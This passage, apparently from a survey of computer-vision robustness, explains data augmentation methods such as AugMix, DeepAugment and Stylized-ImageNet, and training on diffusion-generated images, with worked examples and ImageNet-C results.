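Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared pixel values. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which affects all frequencies equally, overwhelms the weak high ones. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. Noise training tended to help on corruptions with a high share and hurt on those with a low share.

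High frequencies help an ordinary network identify objects. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to their high frequencies, accuracy was still above 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the pictures. Noise destroys this information, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on low frequencies instead. This makes it more vulnerable to fog, which alters the low frequencies.

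The team tested this by adding a single wave at a time to the test images. Ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise-trained networks did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest. Training a ResNet-50 on low-pass filtered images, which lack fine detail, had similar effects to noise training. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 60.0% on frosted-glass blur and fell from 57.2% to 40.3% on fog. Training on high-pass filtered images reversed the pattern, with accuracy of 64.6% on fog and 34.6% on frosted-glass blur.

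The account is much weaker for low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average frequency profile as fog and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because these carry most of the information in a photograph.

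Networks also differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity from the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input, and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

### AutoAugment and RandAugment

A varied set of image changes might protect against more corruptions than one kind of noise does. AutoAugment, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, searches for such a set automatically. Each candidate set, called a policy, lists short sequences of operations, such as a rotation followed by posterising (reducing the number of colour levels), with a probability and a strength for each operation. The search repeatedly generates a policy, trains a small network with it, and uses the network's accuracy on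 held-out images to choose the next one.

AutoAugment's search optimises accuracy on clean images, but the resulting policy also improves robustness. Yin and colleagues tested it without the brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the benchmark. On the nine ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise, AutoAugment averaged 58.9% accuracy, about 5 points more than either ordinary training or training with noise, although accuracy fell on zoom blur alone.

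RandAugment, from 2019, replaces the compute-heavy search with random choice. It picks a few operations at random for each image and applies them all at the same strength. The developer only has to tune the number of operations and the strength, which takes a handful of training runs.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly by training CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption except one, then testing them on the one left out. Accuracy on the omitted corruption was 85.0% for frosted-glass blur, compared with 56.8% for ordinary training, and 90.2% for contrast, compared with 82.3%. Some of the training corruptions closely resemble the omitted one, so these results are an optimistic estimate of how well variety protects against something new.

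### How AugMix works

Applying several operations in a row gives more variety, but it can also damage an image until the object is hard to recognise. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, addressed this by blending several altered copies with the original. They used AutoAugment's operations, including posterising, but removed five that might overlap with ImageNet-C (contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and cutout) and added no blur or noise. For each training image, the program does the following:

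1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations at random strengths, and apply each chain to the original image.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and blend the three results pixel by pixel.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the original with the result of step 2, giving the original a weight of $m$.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to make a second altered version.
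5. Run the original and both altered versions through the network, and compute the loss.

An invented example follows one pixel in a photograph of a red mug. Its red value is 200. The first chain rotates the picture, so that a piece of wall with the value 120 moves to this position. The second chain shifts the picture and posterises it, which gives 160. The third solarises it, meaning that it inverts bright values, and 200 becomes 55. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is

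$$0.5\times120 + 0.3\times160 + 0.2\times55 = 119$$

If $m$ is 0.6, the final value is $0.6\times200 + 0.4\times119$, or about 168. The same weights apply to every pixel, so the new picture shows the original mug with fainter, distorted copies laid over it.

The loss has two parts. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and $y$ is the label, the network minimises

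$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures disagreement between the three predictions:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\|M)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|M)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2\|M)\Big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

Suppose the only classes are "mug" and "bowl", and the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.7 and 0.5 for the altered versions. The average $M$ is then 0.7 for "mug" and 0.3 for "bowl". The three Kullback–Leibler divergences from $M$ are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence, their average, is 0.068. With a weight $\lambda$ of 12, this adds 0.81 to the loss, while the label term adds 0.11. The network could remove this penalty by giving the same prediction for all three versions.

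Ordinary augmentation applies the label to every altered copy, but AugMix applies it only to the original image. The altered versions affect training only through the consistency penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts of AugMix one at a time to a CIFAR-10 network and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%, and the full method lowered it to 11.2%. Using one random chain per image gave 17.0%, so simple variety accounts for well over half of the gain. Adding the consistency penalty to the single chain gave 14.7%, and blending without the penalty gave 13.1%. Adding more blending by combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends two different training images, raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

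On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the corruption error for all 15 corruption types, including fog (from 75 to 67) and contrast (from 79 to 58), so it avoided the trade-off seen with noise training. In the single-wave test on CIFAR-10, it also made the network much more robust at middle and high frequencies without reducing robustness at low ones.

### AugMax and adversarial mixing

AugMix draws its blending weights at random, so many of the images it makes are easy for the network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept the random operations but chose the weights adversarially. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $g(x;m,w)$ be the blended image with chain weights $w$ and original weight $m$. AugMax looks for

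$$m^*, w^* = \arg\max_{m,\,w}\; L\big(\theta;\,g(x;m,w),\,y\big)$$

The search starts from random blending weights and takes a few gradient steps that increase the loss. If the network recognises a rotated mug but not a solarised one, the search shifts weight from the rotated image to the solarised one. Training then combines the label loss on the original, the label loss on this harder blend and a consistency penalty.

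AugMax's harder images vary so much that the method alone brought little improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore added a normalisation layer that rescales some of the network's features separately for each image. On CIFAR-100-C, plain AugMix reached 64.6% accuracy, AugMix with the new layer 65.0%, and AugMax with the layer 66.4%. Most of the gain over plain AugMix therefore comes from the adversarial weights, although they work well only with the layer.

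On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18. Its mean corruption error was 87.5 with ordinary training, 83.1 with AugMix and 82.6 with AugMax. AugMax's half-point improvement over AugMix is small, given that training took about 45% longer and clean accuracy was about 0.4 points lower.

Using adversarial search to set the strengths of the operations as well as the weights reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100-C to 38.7%, below the 48.5% of ordinary training. Varying the transformations randomly seems to matter more than making them difficult.

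### How DeepAugment works

AugMix and AutoAugment draw their operations from a short list of standard edits. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which produces stranger distortions by damaging a neural network that outputs images. They used EDSR, an existing network that enlarges pictures and adds detail, and CAE, another existing network that compresses and reconstructs them.

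When either network works properly, its output looks much like its input. DeepAugment passes a training photograph through the network but randomly changes some of the weights or activations, which are the values passed between layers. It may set weights to zero, reverse their signs or transpose them, and it may blur or drop activations. The output usually still shows the same object in the same place, but with altered colours, edges and surface detail. Unlike a rotation, the type of distortion also varies with the content of the photograph.

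The program first saves a full distorted copy of ImageNet from each of the two networks. The classifier then trains on both copies and the original photographs, all with the original labels.

The method doesn't depend on what the two networks have learned. A variant called Noise2Net uses small networks with random weights, built from blocks of the form

$$\mathrm{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon f(x)$$

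where $f$ is the random network and $\varepsilon$ controls the strength. For a pixel with the value 100, if $f$ gives −40 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the result is 80. Because each block adds its change to the original image, the object usually remains recognisable.

### Stylized-ImageNet and the preference for texture

Stylized-ImageNet deliberately replaces the surface texture of images, which DeepAugment disturbs only as a side effect. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the dataset in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* because they suspected that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as a cat's fur, rather than by outline.

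To measure this, they built a cue-conflict test of 1,280 images in which shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test has 16 broad categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

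If a network gives 10 shape answers, 30 texture answers and 60 answers that match neither, its shape bias is 25%. The score compares only the shape and texture answers, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1% and AlexNet in 42.9%.

Stylized-ImageNet gives every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting, from a collection of 79,434. The method, called AdaIN, first passes the photograph and the painting through a network that responds to visual patterns. For each type of pattern, it then adjusts the photograph's responses $z$ so that their mean and standard deviation match the painting's:

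$$z' = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{z-\mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}} + \mu_{\text{painting}}$$

Suppose one pattern has a mean response of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the photograph, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the painting. A response of 8 in the photograph is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 12. A second network then turns the adjusted responses back into a picture. Each pattern's strongest responses stay in the same places, which preserves the photograph's layout and outlines. The overall strength of each pattern, which largely determines the texture, now comes from the painting and gives no information about the class.

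A test with a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels confirmed that stylisation had removed the useful texture. When the network was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, its top five guesses included the right class 70.0% of the time. On Stylized-ImageNet, this fell to 10.0%.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The gain is convincing because the cue-conflict images used to measure it were made with a different style-transfer method from the training images. But training on stylised images alone made the network much less accurate on photographs.

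| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% |
| Both | 74.59% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 76.72% |

Joint training recovered most of the loss and improved robustness to 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, all except zoom blur and brightness. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improved robustness to greater reliance on shape, which noise and weather disturb less than texture. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because stylised images also vary widely in colour and fine detail, and that variety alone may improve robustness.

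### ImageNet-C results for ResNet-50

The table lists each method's ImageNet-C result for ResNet-50, taken from the papers that introduced or compared the methods. Lower values are better. The last column gives the change from the same study's network trained without the method.

| Training | Study | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of random noise | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 | 24.5% | 74.3 | −6.3 |
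| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | same | 22.8% | 72.7 | −7.9 |
| Random AutoAugment | same | 23.6% | 76.1 | −4.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | same | 27.2% | 73.3 | −7.3 |
| AugMix | same | 22.4% | 68.4 | −12.2 |
| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | same | 25.2% | 64.9 | −15.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 25.4% | 69.3 | −7.4 |
| DeepAugment | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | – | 60.4 | −16.3 |
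| DeepAugment and AugMix | same | – | 53.6 | −23.1 |

Changes relative to an ordinary ResNet-50 are more comparable across studies than raw scores. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.6 in the 2019 AugMix experiments and 76.7 in the other two studies, although its clean error was 23.9% in both cases. The two Stylized-ImageNet scores differ by 4 points, but the improvements are almost identical.

The amount of training also differed. Networks using AutoAugment and AugMix trained for 180 passes through the data, twice as many as usual, which may explain some of their advantage on clean images. Geirhos and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 45 passes through a dataset twice as large. With DeepAugment, each pass covers three versions of every photograph.

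The table doesn't include RandAugment. Random AutoAugment is related, but it draws a separate strength for each operation instead of tuning a shared one.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) evaluated three of these ResNet-50 networks in the same way. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2% for the ordinary network, 48.3% with AugMix, and 58.1% with DeepAugment and AugMix together. These results support the ranking in the table, and the differences in clean accuracy are far too small to explain the gains.

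The same experiments included an alternative that needs no retraining. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal features using averages recorded during training. Benz and colleagues recalculated these averages from 32 unlabelled images with the same corruption as the test images. This raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 48.7%, about the same as AugMix without recalculation. It also raised AugMix to 56.7% and AugMix combined with DeepAugment to 63.3%. Unlike augmentation, however, recalculation requires a batch of images that all share the current corruption.

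All of these scores come from one set of corruptions, and the gains did not fully carry over in a later retest on dissimilar ones. DeepAugment also helped on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, but not on shopfronts photographed in a different country.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

RandAugment became the most widely used of these methods in standard training. From 2021, ImageNet training recipes for vision transformers such as DeiT and Swin included it, mainly to raise clean accuracy.

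Researchers still use several of the other methods as baselines. The 2026 experiments with printed photographs by Yuan and colleagues included a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares AugMix, RandAugment, DeepAugment, StyleAug (which randomises an image's style) and PixMix (which blends in pictures such as fractals). These studies do not show whether developers commonly use the methods to train new models.

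In the 2025 comparison, every method that produced some images close to the originals made classifiers more robust overall than ordinary training did. AugMix, which produced many such images, gave some of the most robust classifiers, while StyleAug produced none and did not improve robustness. The networks that improved by 7 points with Stylized-ImageNet also trained on the untouched photographs, which may explain why they gained from stylised images when StyleAug did not.

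## Augmented and generated images as substitutes for real ones

Altering existing photographs costs much less than collecting and labelling new ones. How well it substitutes for them depends on how many new photographs would bring the same gain in accuracy. The same test applies to entirely new images produced by generative models.

### How many real images an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, computed an exchange rate between augmentation and real data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CINIC-10, which has about 200,000 tiny images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They varied the number of training images $x$, with and without augmentation, and fitted a curve to the accuracies:

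$$f(x) = a x^{-c} + b$$

As $x$ grows, the first term shrinks and accuracy levels off at $b$. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the number of extra real images the augmentation is worth is

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

Suppose a network reaches 85% accuracy with 50,000 images and augmentation, but would need 120,000 images without augmentation. The augmentation then substitutes for 70,000 images.

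The number of extra real images an augmentation is worth depends on the size of the dataset. TrivialAug applies one randomly chosen operation from a list of 14 to each image. Combined with flips and crops, it was worth about 100,000 extra images for a dataset of 50,000, but its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips were worth less on small datasets but stayed useful up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated well beyond the size of CINIC-10. This pattern agrees with the theory of Chen and colleagues, in which more data reduces variance but not the bias that augmentation adds.

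Geiping and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10, whose images were processed slightly differently, and on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows how many unaltered images match 48,000 augmented ones, as a multiple of 48,000. A value of 2 means 96,000 images, and a value below 1 means the augmentation did harm.

| Augmentation | CINIC-10 (in-distribution) | CIFAR-10 (slight shift) | CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) |
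|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No equivalent |
| AugMix | 1.14 | 3.31 | No equivalent |
| RandAugment | 2.49 | 4.02 | No equivalent |

"No equivalent" means that the augmented network scored above the level at which the unaugmented curve flattens out. If the curve is right, no number of extra CINIC-10 images would match that score. This is unsurprising for blur, which is among the test corruptions. Even replacing each image with a single TrivialAug copy, which kept the training set the same size, had no equivalent on CIFAR-10-C, though it lowered in-distribution accuracy.

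The extra images in this comparison always come from the same source as the originals. More photographs from that source could not supply the missing variation, but photographs from a more varied source might.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, found a similar limit with images from a generative model. The model turns each random vector into an image, so they could generate training images from one region of vectors and test images from regions that overlapped with it less and less. Doubling the training set without widening its region left a small ResNet about as sensitive to the shift as before. RandAugment made every network they tested more robust, but accuracy still dropped by around 10% under the shift.

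### How a diffusion model supplies training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures in varying amounts, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A text-to-image model also receives a caption. At each step it can make one prediction with the caption, $\varepsilon_{\text{text}}$, and one without, $\varepsilon_{\text{none}}$, and combine them:

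$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{text}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

A larger guidance weight $w$ makes generated images fit their captions better but also makes them more alike. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) got the most useful training images with weights of only 1.0 to 1.25 (*Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*).

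The simplest way to get labelled images from a text-to-image generator is to put each class name into a caption, such as "a photo of a mug", and use the class as the label. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) used 80 caption templates, some of which asked for sketches or other renditions. Class names can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" may produce a bird or a machine. Azizi and colleagues reduced such mismatches between image and label by fine-tuning their generator on ImageNet.

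Editing starts from a real photograph instead of pure noise. The program adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, and the model removes it while following a caption such as "a mug in the snow". Adding less noise keeps the result closer to the original. To change only the background, the program can keep the object's pixels fixed while the model fills in the rest. Bansal and Grover tested editing with captions that named the class, but they did not set out to change the background or weather.

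Some generated images do not show the class in their caption. Developers can filter these out by measuring the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for its class name. Bansal and Grover tried this on test images, discarding those whose similarity to "a photo of a [class name]" was below 0.3. The accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet rose from 55.9% to 73.2% on the generated images. It also rose from 79.3% to 90.8% on real photographs, so the filter probably removes many correctly labelled but difficult images. If applied to training data, it could discard the unusual examples that a developer wanted the generator to supply.

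### Generators trained on outside data

A generator trained on a large outside collection can add variation that the classifier's training set lacks. Bansal and Grover tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model. They trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, on 1.3 million real ImageNet images, 1.3 million generated images, or both. They repeated the experiment after fine-tuning the generator on ImageNet.

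| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
| Generated | 32.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% |
| Generated after fine-tuning | 38.1% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| Real and generated | 78.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| Real and generated after fine-tuning | 78.0% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 37.5% |

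Generated images alone were a poor substitute for real ones. Adding them to the real images raised accuracy by 15.1 points on sketches and 14.0 on renditions. Accuracy on the standard test did not change, so a general improvement in the classifier can't explain these gains. Accuracy fell slightly on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain ordinary photographs.

Bansal and Grover also report effective robustness, averaged over five networks. It is highest for training on generated images alone, at 49.9 points on ObjectNet. But the ResNeXt-50 trained this way scored only 19.4% on ObjectNet, so the straight line they fitted must predict an accuracy far below zero for such weak models. The 49.9-point figure is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

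The gains on sketches and renditions come partly from the fact that the generator was asked to produce such images. A smaller experiment isolated this effect by adding 130,000 generated images to 130,000 real ones from 100 ImageNet classes. Its figures are averages over three networks.

| Added to the real images | Standard test | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 28.4% | 49.8% | 42.3% |
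| "A photo of a" captions | 87.4% | 35.7% | 59.5% | 44.9% |
| 80 caption templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 47.5% |
| Edited real images | 87.4% | 46.7% | 71.4% | 47.9% |
| DeepAugment | 86.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% | 44.9% |
| Images from a generator trained on ImageNet | 86.7% | 27.9% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Prompting only for photographs still added 7.3 points on sketches and 9.7 on renditions. Varied captions added much more, but DeepAugment, which needs no text-to-image model, came within 4 points of the varied captions on all four tests. The generator trained only on ImageNet did not help on sketches.

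In *Fake it till you make it* (2022), several classifiers trained only on Stable Diffusion images scored higher on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than one trained on real images when there were 100 classes, but not when there were 1,000. In *MixDiff* (2024), self-supervised networks trained on equal numbers of real and generated images did better on average across shifted test sets than networks trained on either kind alone.

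Fine-tuning the generator is more useful when the test images resemble the training images. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, on ImageNet and generated 1.2 million images. They tested 12 combinations of network and image size on the standard validation set. Networks trained only on generated images were 6 to 8 points less accurate than those trained on real images. Adding the generated images to the 1.2 million real ones raised accuracy in all 12 cases, by 0.29 to 1.78 points.

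Azizi and colleagues found that adding high-resolution generated images to the real training images first raised a ResNet-50's accuracy, then lowered it. Accuracy was 76.39% with the real images alone, 78.12% with 1.2 million generated images added, 76.34% when generated images outnumbered real ones four to one, and 73.70% at nine to one. With 64 × 64 images, accuracy was still rising at nine to one. They suggest that bias in the generator may cause the decline. They did not test on shifted data.

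Fine-tuning the generator brings its images closer to ImageNet but can make them less useful under distribution shift. In Bansal and Grover's experiment, it removed most of the gain on sketches and all of the gain on renditions. The Imagen and Stable Diffusion accuracies are not directly comparable because they come from different generators.

These results date from 2022 to 2024, and the quality of generated images still limits their use. According to *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026), generated images can reduce accuracy when developers add them indiscriminately, because they contain artefacts and differ from real data. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that few studies have examined how generated training images affect robustness to corruptions.

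When images from a pretrained generator improve a classifier, the gain may come from the photographs the generator was trained on rather than from generation itself. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining data matched or beat its generated ones. A developer who can search that data may do better to retrieve suitable photographs than to generate new images.

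### Generators trained only on the classifier's images

Kua and Song removed this outside knowledge by training each generator only on the classifier's own training set. If that set has no photographs of mugs at night, the generator has none to learn from. Its output may still help a classifier generalise, because the generator can combine features of the training images in new ways and its design makes some kinds of image more likely than others.

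The researchers used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). They trained four generators and four kinds of classifier from scratch and added as many as eight generated images for each real one.

Their theory bounds a classifier's excess risk, which is how far its expected loss $R$ on new real images lies above $R^*$, the lowest that any classifier of its kind could reach. Let $n$ be the number of real training images and $\alpha$ the number of generated images per real one. Constant factors aside, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

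$$R - R^* \;\lesssim\; \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G) \;+\; M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}} \;+\; \text{other terms}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G)$ is the total variation distance between the real distribution $P$ and the generated distribution $G$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ assign to the same set of labelled images. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The other terms depend on the training error and on how much the classifier and generator change when one training image changes.

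The first term accounts for imperfections in the generated images, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. Going from one generated image per real image to eight raises the weight on the distance in the first term from 1 to 1.78 and lowers the second term from 71% to 33% of its value without generated images.

The distance is too hard to compute for images, so Kua and Song estimated a lower bound from their classifiers' errors. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of real images and 50% of generated ones, the distance must be at least 0.4. On CIFAR-100, the estimate was 0.70 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), which makes blurry images, and 0.08 for the best diffusion model. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy after adding one extra image for each real one. The last column is a control in which the added images are transformed copies of the real ones.

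| Classifier | Real only | With VAE images | With diffusion images | With transformed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66% | 72.62% | 75.85% | 76.85% |
| ViT | 58.69% | 58.97% | 63.07% | 61.29% |
| Swin-T | 58.66% | 58.63% | 64.47% | 61.41% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92% | 42.48% | 51.43% | 46.55% |

Classification improved most when the generated images were close to the real ones and the classifier had room to improve. The weakest classifier, ConvNeXt-V2, gained 9.5 points from diffusion images, while the strongest, ResNet-18, lost 0.8. Part of the gain came from longer training, because the classifiers made the same number of passes through a dataset twice as large. The transformed copies, which lengthened training by the same amount, accounted for about half of ConvNeXt-V2's gain. Across the study, ordinary augmentation reached most of the largest gains.

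The amount of real data also mattered. With only a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images, diffusion-generated images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.07% to 55.39%, even though the generator was trained on only that fifth. Transformed copies of the real images raised accuracy to 55.56%.

Results on the medical images were mixed. On DermaMNIST, adding eight images from one diffusion model for each real image raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.35% to 82.83%, while images from another lowered the ViT's from 77.64% to 72.62%. About two-thirds of the real images belong to one class, but the added images were spread equally over all seven, so the change in class proportions may have affected these results.

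The bound helps explain the direction of these effects but does not predict their size. With its other terms set aside, the bound falls only if the distance is small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 45,000 real training images in CIFAR-10, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.005, but the estimated distance was at least 0.03 even for the best generator. Generated images still clearly helped three of the four CIFAR-10 classifiers.

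Kua and Song tested only on the datasets' official test sets, so their study doesn't show whether these generators protect against distribution shift. The closest evidence comes from Bansal and Grover's comparison, where using an ImageNet-trained generator led to a small loss on sketches and gains of 5.2 points on renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet. That generator had learned from all 1,000 classes while the classifier saw only 100, so it drew on data beyond the classifier's own.

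In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), another intermediate case, the CIFAR-10 generator and classifier learned from separate sets of real images, so the generated images gave the classifier some new information. Adding more generated images raised accuracy as long as the generator's distribution was close to the real one. The generator reproduced some classes better than others, which affected the classifier's accuracy on each class.

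### Domain randomisation

A simulator can supply variation without learning from photographs. In domain randomisation, a developer renders 3D objects and varies nuisance factors over a wide range, including unrealistic settings. A simulated mug might appear under green light on a striped table, then in near-darkness against a random pattern. Training minimises the average loss over these random scenes, as training with augmentation does over random transformations.

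Simulated images do not need to look real, because they are meant to vary enough that real photographs fall within the range of variation the classifier has learned to ignore. Choosing the background independently of the object also breaks misleading correlations between the two, since a simulated tortoise can appear in the sea as often as on land.

The simulator still limits what the classifier can learn. If every mug in it has a handle, changing the light and background won't teach the classifier about mugs without handles. Rendered images may also share flaws that photographs lack, and randomising other factors does not remove those flaws.

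As a baseline for their adversarial training, Ruan and colleagues added renders from random viewpoints to a ResNet-50's training photographs. The renders helped considerably on new simulated objects but hardly at all on the real photographs in ObjectNet. This is a limited example, because the researchers randomised the camera position but not every nuisance factor.

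## Whether the gains carry over to shifts not trained for

Developers can rarely predict every distortion a classifier will meet, so augmentation is far more useful if training on one set of changes also protects against others. In experiments since 2018, this protection has depended heavily on how similar the changes are.

### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. They trained each network on one type of distortion and tested it on the others. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either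 one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

Networks trained on a given distortion beat human observers on it by a large margin, so lack of capacity does not explain their failure on other distortions. The observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and had no special training on the distortions, but they were still more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks on nearly all of them. Broad robustness is therefore possible in principle.

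Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more distortions did not make networks accurate on a kind of noise they had not seen. They trained networks on all the image types in their study except one kind of noise. The networks reached high accuracy on the eight types they were trained on, including another kind of noise, but scored 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained directly on that noise scored above 70%.

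When Yin and colleagues trained on every corruption except frosted-glass blur on CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with that blur was still high, possibly because the training corruptions included other blurs. But training on one of the two kinds of noise did not help with the other, even though they look similar to people. A measure of similarity between distortions therefore needs to reflect how they affect a network as well as how they look.

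### Minimal sample distance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) developed such a measure in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They suspected that the usual precaution of keeping the test corruptions out of training was not enough. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, geometric augmentations such as shifts greatly reduced error on motion blur, although none of them was a blur. Colour augmentations did not help. They had combined the augmentations as AugMix does, by overlaying altered copies of a picture, and several overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

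To compare transformations, they used a network trained with only standard augmentation. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the vector in its last hidden layer for image $x$. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to this vector:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if they move the vectors in similar directions by similar amounts, even if they change the pixels differently. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

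$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\Big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}\big[f(c)\big]\Big\|$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a large random sample of transformations from the scheme. The formula depends only on the transformation that comes closest to the average effect of the corruption.

Suppose, for example, that the vectors have only two numbers and the corruption's average is (4, 0). The scheme produces three transformations, at (4, 1), (0, 5) and (−4, 0). The minimal sample distance is 1, the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest transformation. The average of the three transformations is (0, 2), which is about 4.5 away from the corruption's average. Comparing averages would therefore make the scheme look like a poor match, although a third of its images closely resemble the corruption.

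Mintun and colleagues chose the minimal sample distance because a network can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise, which inserts stray bright and dark pixels, and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

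### Similarity predicts error

In their main experiment, Mintun and colleagues used nine of AugMix's basic operations, five geometric and four that change colour. They treated each subset of the nine, including the empty one, as an augmentation scheme, which gave $2^9 = 512$ schemes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with each scheme and measured the network's error on the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They also computed each scheme's minimal sample distance to each corruption, using 100,000 sampled augmentations.

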